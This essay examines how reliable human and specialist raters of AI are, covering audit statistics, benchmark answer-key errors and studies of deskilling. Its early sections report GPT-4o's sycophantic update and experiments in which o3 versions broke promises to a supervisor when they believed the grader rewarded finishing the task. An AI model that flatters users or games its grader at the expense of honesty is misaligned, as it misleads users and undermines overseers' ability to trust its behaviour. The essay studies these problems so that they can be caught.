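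OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025 with GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people used. The company finished releasing an update to the model on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this update came to be released. The company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this, combined with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Before release, the update did well on the company's standard tests and in a small user trial, but none of the tests the company used to decide on the release measured sycophancy.

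OpenAI also had experienced model designers talk to the new model. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem. The company weighed these impressions against the good test results and the users' approval and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

Users' ratings were used in both the training and the trial, so users' liking for agreeable answers could raise the model's score in both. A trial with ten times as many users would probably have given the same result. The designers could do better because they judged the model by OpenAI's description of how it should behave, not by whether they enjoyed the conversation. But one case isn't enough to judge how reliable such misgivings are, and OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers have had doubts about updates that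 turned out to be fine.

OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when user trials look good. It also planned to let some users volunteer to test models before release. These volunteers would be engaged non-experts, and they might also favour flattering answers unless OpenAI asked them to look for flattery.

### Models that aim for the grader's approval

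Wen and colleagues' models could learn to mislead people without taking into account who was judging them. More capable models can work out what a grader wants and act on it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested this with a kind of reversal test. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training.

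The researchers trained two copies of each version on invented documents. The first copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The second copy's documents swapped these preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. The second copy should break the promise more often if the version follows the leadership, and the first copy should do so if it follows the grader.

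The late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. In coding tasks about style, later versions also tended to side more with the grader, though the trend was stronger on some tasks. The researchers changed the models' beliefs through training, since a model that reads about the grader in its instructions may behave well because it suspects a test.

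The grader in these experiments was an automated process, and the versions tested were not the finished product. But the results also matter for human raters, whose judgments often shape automated graders. A model that optimizes for the grader's approval gives good answers wherever the grader judges correctly, so developers can't use that grader's scores to tell it apart from a model that does what they want. The two models behave differently only where the grader is wrong, which can happen when raters share an error.

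### Errors in specialists' answer keys

Specialists also approve wrong answers, which often end up in the answer key. Humanity's Last Exam is a test of 2,500 very hard questions on many academic subjects, compiled by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI from specialists' contributions. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse used people and AI to check the exam's biology and chemistry questions against published literature. It concluded that about 29% had wrong or misleading answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The exam's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answers fully.

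The exam's makers reported lower figures in *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). Experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The estimate rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to count an answer as disputed. Some of the gap between the makers' figures and FutureHouse's may therefore come from what each counted as an error. Many of the bad answers were probably individual contributors' mistakes that hurried reviewers let through, rather than beliefs shared by the whole profession.

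The makers probably made the problem worse by keeping mainly questions that leading models got wrong, since a model's correct answer is marked wrong when the key is wrong. Suppose specialists submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong keys, and a model correctly answers 80% of the other 950. The filter keeps 190 questions with correct keys and nearly all of the 50 with wrong keys, so the share with wrong keys rises from 5% to about 21%. A company that selects test items because models fail them should have someone recheck the keys before it scores any raters.

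In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) went through the whole exam. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Two teams of experts independently proposed each repair, and others made the final decision. Eight models scored 7–10 percentage points higher on the new version, and 30–40 points higher on questions whose original wording or answer was wrong.

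The number of revised questions overstates the number of wrong answers, since some revisions fixed unclear wording or notation. The rise in scores is also weaker evidence than it looks, because reviewers could see answers from AI models. If these led reviewers to accept a model's mistake, scores would rise without the exam's answers becoming more accurate. The researchers say that experts always made the final decision, but they work at Alibaba, which develops its own models. The exam's makers have since released their own refined version, HLE-Diamond, which has 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists it among the nine tests in its index.

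Models can still help find specialists' errors by showing which answers to recheck. *BioEVAL* (2026) tests bioengineering knowledge with 380 multiple-choice questions. After 21 models took the test, specialists rechecked the 20 questions that the fewest models answered correctly, where the answer key may be wrong. They also rechecked 20 that every model answered correctly, which may be too easy or may reflect a mistake that specialists and models both learned. But the reviewers came from the same group of institutions that wrote the test, and some may have known whose questions they were checking. Reviewers from elsewhere would have been less likely to share the writers' assumptions.

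### Working out the error rate from an audit

Reviewers who pick the most suspicious items can find many errors, but they can't estimate how common errors are overall. That requires an audit, in which someone makes a second, independent judgment of a random sample. Suppose raters have flagged 8% of 10,000 chatbot answers as faulty. The company draws 500 of them at random from the full 10,000, and specialists judge these without seeing the raters' verdicts.

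| | Specialists flag | Specialists approve | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters flag | 35 | 3 | 38 |
| Raters approve | 20 | 442 | 462 |
| Total | 55 | 445 | 500 |

The specialists flagged 17 more answers than the raters did, or 3.4% of the sample. Adding this to the raters' rate for all 10,000 answers gives a corrected rate of

0.08 + (20 − 3) / 500 = 0.114, or 11.4%.

The standard error is

√(20 + 3 − (20 − 3)² / 500) / 500 ≈ 0.0095,

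so the 95% interval is 11.4% give or take about 1.9 points.

The company could also ignore the raters and use only the specialists' verdicts. They found faults in 55 of 500 answers, or 11.0%, with a margin of 2.7 points. They would have to judge about 1,100 answers to reduce the margin to 1.9, so using the raters' verdicts saves more than half of the specialists' work, even though the raters missed 20 of the 55 faults.

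The corrected rate doesn't identify the faulty answers that the raters missed. At the rate in the sample (20 in 462), there are about 400 of them among the 9,200 that the raters approved. The company can look for a pattern in the 20 it has found. If most lack a warning about a drug interaction, it can send every answer that names two drugs to a pharmacist.

An audit can also show whether raters share their errors, if the company keeps each rater's verdict. Suppose five raters judged every answer and each missed 36% of the faults. If their misses were independent, all five would miss only 0.6% of the faults, or less than one of the 55. If the specialists find three or four faults that all five raters missed, the raters very probably share a blind spot.

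### When an audit finds nothing

An audit can find no errors even when some exist. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n randomly chosen items is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so the company can be 95% confident only that the rate is below 3/n. With 500 clean items, that limit is 0.6%, or 60 errors in 10,000 answers.

The limit is much higher for small groups of items. *MisleadQA* (2026), a test of how misleading context affects language models, audited 150 of its 959 main items and found a problem with one. That is a rate of 0.67%, but the true rate could be as high as about 3%. Two of the groups in the sample contained just 15 items each. All of these passed, but the error rate in either group could still be about 18%. (For such small samples, the rule of 3/n gives a slightly high figure, in this case 20%.)

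*MisleadQA* also assumed that the facts in its sources were correct. Its auditors checked only whether the texts followed the intended design, so their clean result doesn't rule out well-constructed items based on false facts. A company's auditors can miss errors in the same way if they only check whether raters followed the instructions, since the instructions may be wrong.

If specialists share the raters' error, the faulty answer will be among the 442 that both groups approved. Ecologists have a formula for estimating how many animals two surveys both missed, based on how many each survey saw. If every flag marks a real fault, the formula gives 20 × 3 / 35, or about two faults in the sample that both groups missed. But it assumes that the groups miss faults independently. If neither group knows about a newly discovered drug interaction, there could be ten faults that both missed, and the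 table would be the same.

Ten in 500 is 2%, so the true rate would be about 13.4%. Auditing all 10,000 answers would narrow the margin of error but leave the estimate near 11.4%. Having another specialist settle the 23 disagreements wouldn't help either, because the missed faults are all among the answers the groups agreed on. The company would need evidence that doesn't depend on what either group believes, such as hospital records showing that patients who took the two drugs together bled more often.

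## Keeping raters able to judge without AI help

Hospital records take a long time to accumulate, so a company will mostly depend on people to notice when its AI system is wrong. These people must be able to judge an answer without the system's help, but those who work with AI every day may lose that ability, a loss researchers call deskilling.

### Losing a skill and never forming it

A pharmacist who has checked drug combinations for twenty years may become less thorough after letting an AI system do it for two. A non-expert who uses the same system from the first day may never get into the habit of looking up every pair of medicines. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, uses "deskilling" only for the first case, the decay of an existing skill. Some researchers call the second case "never-skilling".

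Deskilling is easier to notice than a failure to learn in the first place, because a deskilled rater starts to fail tests they used to pass. In principle, the remedy is fairly obvious, which is to bring back the practice that the AI replaced. A rater who never learned to judge alone has no earlier score to compare with, and with help from an AI that is usually right, their record may look as good as anyone's.

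Never-skilling is probably the greater risk for engaged non-experts, who learn most of the job by doing it. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) argues that people acquire abilities by trying, failing and revising, so an assistant that does these things for them may keep them from developing those abilities. The argument is theoretical, but several experiments on learning have produced results consistent with it.

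### The Polish colonoscopy study

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey in which 77% of US physicians feared losing skills by relying too much on AI. The best-known evidence that this happens comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor moves a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor looks. Like a rater with AI help, the doctor is searching for things that are easy to miss while an AI points out some of them.

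*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. From then on, the clinics used it on some days and not on others. The study compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors averaged about 28 years of experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

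| Colonoscopies without AI | Before AI arrived | After AI arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with at least one adenoma found | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Adenomas found per patient | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas found per patient | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Patients with cancer found | 0.8% | 1.2% |

The share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the drop, but something other than AI may have changed.

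The earlier and later groups were made up of different patients. The later group was slightly younger, which should lower detection, and included more men, which should raise it. Adjusting for sex and for whether patients were over 60 left the result almost unchanged, but the groups could still differ in other ways. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the season also changed.

The clinics also became much busier. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in an earlier period of about the same length. Busy doctors may hurry, and the study has no data on withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera out. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*,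 a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, points out that this could have significantly affected detection.

Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients even with the AI on, compared with 28.4% before it was introduced. The difference could be due to chance, a change in patients or workload, or a loss of skill that the AI only half made up for.

The decline was also uneven. The five female doctors' detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 male doctors' rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. I estimate from these figures that the five women account for about two thirds of the missing detections. Perhaps they had more skill to lose, or their earlier rate was unusually high by chance and returned to normal. Budzyń and colleagues raise the second possibility for the two clinics that had the highest initial rates and the largest declines.

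*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) lists another objection, that a real loss of skill is hard to reconcile with the lack of a significant decline in the study's secondary outcomes. This objection seems weaker than the others. The number of adenomas found per patient fell by 20%, almost exactly in proportion to the main result, but the drop missed significance (p = 0.07) because the counts vary a lot between patients. The number of advanced adenomas found did not fall, but they were so rare that the doctors could have missed up to half of those they used to find without the study detecting it.

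### Later studies in Japan and Norway

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed one Japanese centre for three years after it installed AI in half of its examination rooms. They analysed 4,712 patients, matching those examined with AI to similar patients examined without it. In the examinations without AI, doctors who started with high detection rates improved, while those who started with low rates showed no significant change.

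The study compared examinations with and without AI, rather than doctors who had and had not used it, so three years of ordinary practice could have hidden a loss. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomes the result but notes that the study left out beginners and that some of the researchers had developed the AI system. (The editorial also says that the Polish decline was greatest among less experienced doctors, which is wrong, since all 19 were very experienced.)

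*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter to the same journal, reports a more worrying result from the Japanese data. Without AI, doctors found large adenomas and cancers significantly more often, and the rate of invasive cancer was more than twice as high. The letter suggests that the AI may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths. This result concerns work with AI rather than skill without it, but it suggests that a company that counts only how many faults its raters find could miss a shift from catching dangerous omissions to catching typing errors.

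The Norwegian trial took the AI away again. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, had 13 doctors do 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after they lost it. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. (A polyp is any growth on the bowel wall, including an adenoma.)

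| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Their average rate was higher afterwards than at the start, but the difference disappears when the analysis allows for which doctor did each colonoscopy. The three doctors with the lowest initial rates did only 14 to 25 colonoscopies each in the last phase, which raised the group's average. The experienced doctors' small decline could be due to chance, though the data are also compatible with a fall of up to about five points. Between the first and last phases, six of the 13 doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed the same.

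The trial provides little evidence about people who start with AI, since even the inexperienced doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies without it. It also had no group that never used AI, so it can't show whether the inexperienced doctors would otherwise have improved in the roughly 17 months between their first and last phases. If they would have, a flat result means they missed out on learning. The estimate is also imprecise because the numbers in the last phase were small.

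The Polish and Norwegian results for experienced doctors conflict less than they seem to. A comparison of the two studies' odds ratios gives p ≈ 0.07, so the difference between them could be due to chance. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing could also explain it. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. The effect of AI use on unaided work may therefore be temporary. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it, which would affect their attention more than their knowledge.

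Raters who judge some items with AI and some without are in the same position as the Polish doctors. If their unaided work is careless only because they are used to help, a week without AI might fix it. If they have forgotten how to check a claim, they will need practice and perhaps a refresher course.

Evidence on whether older technologies weaken people's skills is mixed. Margondai and colleagues cite reviews of dozens of classroom studies in which calculators improved students' mathematical skills. They also cite research on automation in which pilots mostly kept their manual skills but got worse at diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. Raters' work is more like diagnosing failures than flying by hand. Students with calculators also still have to decide what to calculate, whereas an AI rater can deliver the whole verdict.

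### Experiments on learning

Experiments with learners are more relevant to non-experts who use an assistant from the start. In January 2026 Shen and Tamkin reported on programmers learning an unfamiliar software library. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) says that those who relied on AI gained little speed on average and were worse afterwards at reading and debugging code by themselves. *Brainrot* (2026) adds that the harm was greatest when people used the assistant passively. Raters of AI-written code mostly read code and find bugs, so this result probably applies to them. It is weaker evidence about raters who check medical facts, because they need to learn a routine for finding sources more than a system of rules.

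Grace Liu and colleagues tested mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension in an April 2026 paper. According to *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), AI help improved people's results at first, but they became less persistent and later did worse on their own. Persistence matters in fact-checking because a rater who gives up after one fruitless search is likely to approve a false claim that a third search would have exposed.

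Wu and colleagues ran their own experiment with logic puzzles, in which 124 American graduates put six objects in order using five clues. Everyone worked without AI before and after a 20-minute middle phase. During that phase, a random third had no help, while the others could give up a small or a larger part of their score to learn the correct position of one object. The researchers measured how many objects people placed correctly per minute.

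| Help in the middle phase | Improvement from first to last phase |
|---|---|
| None | 1.95 per minute |
| Expensive | 1.66 per minute |
| Cheap | 1.32 per minute |

The rows are in the order one would expect if easy help slows learning, but the gap between the top and bottom rows could well be chance (two-sided p ≈ 0.2). The groups were equally accurate at the end. They differed most clearly in speed. People who had easy help took 112 seconds per puzzle, and people who had no help took 92. All three groups improved, so at worst the help slowed their learning.

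In the same study, people's scores with AI help overestimated how well they would later do alone, so a company can't judge its raters' unaided skill from their everyday results with AI. People who worked longer on a puzzle before asking for help also improved more, but how often they asked didn't predict improvement. This supports having raters form a view before they see the AI's. However, the link with working time was only just statistically significant, and participants chose how long to try alone, so the more motivated ones may have both tried longer and learned more.

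The puzzles differ from rating because the help was always correct. Participants never had to decide whether to believe it, which is the main thing a rater needs to learn. The experiment also took about an hour, so it can't show what happens over months.

How well people later work without AI seems to depend on the kind of help it gave them. Singh and colleagues describe a study in which high-school students with an unrestricted AI tutor solved more problems while they had it but scored below their classmates once it was gone. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), feedback on how much people were leaving to the AI kept their later unaided scores close to those of a group without AI, though not above them. The paper reports similar results for tutors that withhold the answer.

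AI guidance can also improve how people perform without it. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, trainee surgeons practised stitching a kidney wound while an AI showed them the path an expert's movements would take. In a final test without guidance, they beat the control group on six key measures. The trainees still had to make every stitch themselves, whereas a rater who reads a finished verdict may do almost no judging. Showing raters quotations without a verdict, which helped some fact-checkers, is closer to the guidance the surgeons received, but nobody seems to have tested whether raters learn from the quotations.

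### Measuring the loss

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, give a definition that covers both deskilling and never-skilling. Their "skilling effect" at time t is

λ = average of [Y(AI until t, then none) − Y(no AI at any time)],

where Y is the outcome of a person's decision at time t. Both terms describe unaided work. The first is how well people do after a period with AI, and the second is how well the same people would have done at that moment if they had never had it. A negative result means that AI has left them worse off.

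Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, so the company has to assign raters at random to work with or without AI.

| Raters | Unaided accuracy in January | February to May | Unaided accuracy in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 80% | Work without AI | 84% |
| Group 2 | 80% | Work with AI | 80% |

Group 1 improved with practice, as unaided fact-checkers at Google DeepMind also seem to have done, so the skilling effect is −4 points. This is never-skilling, and a simple before-and-after comparison can't detect it. A company that had only Group 2 would therefore conclude that AI had done no harm.

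The procedure has three steps:

1. All raters judge a block of test items without AI, to check that the groups start level.
2. The company randomly chooses who works with AI for the next few months and who works without it.
3. Both groups judge the same new block of test items without AI, and the company compares their scores.

The last step is worth repeating after the raters have worked without AI for a week or two. If the gap closes quickly, they had probably stopped paying attention, and if it persists, they lack the skill.

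The company should choose the items for the unaided blocks itself. People tend to ask for more help with harder cases, as *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* points out, so a rater who uses AI a lot may score badly later only because their items were harder. Switching the AI on and off at random from item to item isn't enough, because the unaided items are then judged by people who have got used to AI. If their unaided work has deteriorated, the AI looks more helpful than it is. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that this has inflated the apparent benefit of AI in colonoscopy trials.

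Wang and Baiocchi propose a fuller design, in which some people always have AI, some never do, and the rest start or stop at staggered times. This can show whether the effect grows with longer use. Only 51 of the 274 randomised trials they reviewed dealt with repeated exposure. Their method assumes the AI stays the same during the study, so a company that updates its model partway through should start a new measurement.

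Detecting a fall takes a lot of items. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in unaided accuracy from 80% to 74%, a company needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.74 × 0.26) / 0.06² ≈ 770

unaided items in each period, or from each group if it compares two groups in June. It also needs enough raters. Suppose that raters' true accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 6 points. With 20 raters in each group judging about 39 items each, the chance of detecting the drop is only about 55%, because one group may happen to contain better raters. With 100 raters in each group judging eight items each, it is about 75%.

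A company that can't have a group work without AI for months can give everyone AI and have each rater do blocks of work without it in randomly chosen weeks. With about 770 items early on and 770 later, this design can detect a decline in raters' unaided judgment. Like the Norwegian trial, it can't detect a failure to improve.

### What unaided practice costs and what it is worth

Unaided work lowers accuracy if raters do better with AI. Suppose they judge 10,000 answers a month and are right on 92% with AI and 80% without it. If they do 5% of the work unaided, they make 60 more errors a month (500 × 0.12).

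If practising without AI keeps raters' unaided accuracy from falling to 74%, it avoids 600 errors in any month when the AI is unavailable. The practice therefore avoids as many errors as it causes if the AI is out of action for about one month in eleven (60 / 660), which is far more than most companies would expect. Doing 1% of the work unaided would balance out with about seven days of outage a year, but nobody knows whether so little practice would preserve the skill.

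The better argument for unaided practice is that raters need their own judgment even while the AI is running. Suppose the AI is wrong on 10% of answers, and raters who stay in practice correct 50% of its mistakes while other raters correct 40%. Practice would then prevent about 100 errors a month, more than the 60 it adds. The ten-point difference is a guess, since none of these studies measured whether unaided practice makes people better at catching an AI's mistakes.

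The company can also make practice cheaper by having raters record a verdict before they see the AI's, then letting them change it. The final ratings should be about as accurate as usual, so the main expense is the raters' extra time. If judging 500 answers this way takes twice as long, it adds about $1,000 a month at the earlier price of $2 a judgment. But raters may try less hard when they know help is coming, so the company still needs the unaided blocks to measure how well they judge alone.

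Singh and colleagues analyse the same trade-off in a mathematical model of a firm whose AI outperforms its workers but sometimes fails. If workers never change jobs, the firm should give the most hands-on work to the least skilled, who have the most to learn and are the cheapest to train to a useful level. If workers can leave, the firm may do better to invest in the most skilled, who value a job that builds their skills and might otherwise leave. The model also suggests that people can learn most beside an AI that usually works but occasionally fails, because one that never fails gives them no reason to stay ready. The model simplifies how a firm works, and Singh and colleagues did not test its results on real workers.

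A company that hires raters on six-week contracts will find it hard to build a reserve of skill, because most of the people who acquire it will soon leave. It makes more sense to keep a smaller group for longer and train them to work without AI. Singh and colleagues mention several ways that organisations already do this, including requiring people to handle a minimum number of cases before they get access to AI. That rule suits new non-experts particularly well. For example, a rater might have to find missing drug warnings unaided, and pass a test on them, before the company gives them the AI assistant.
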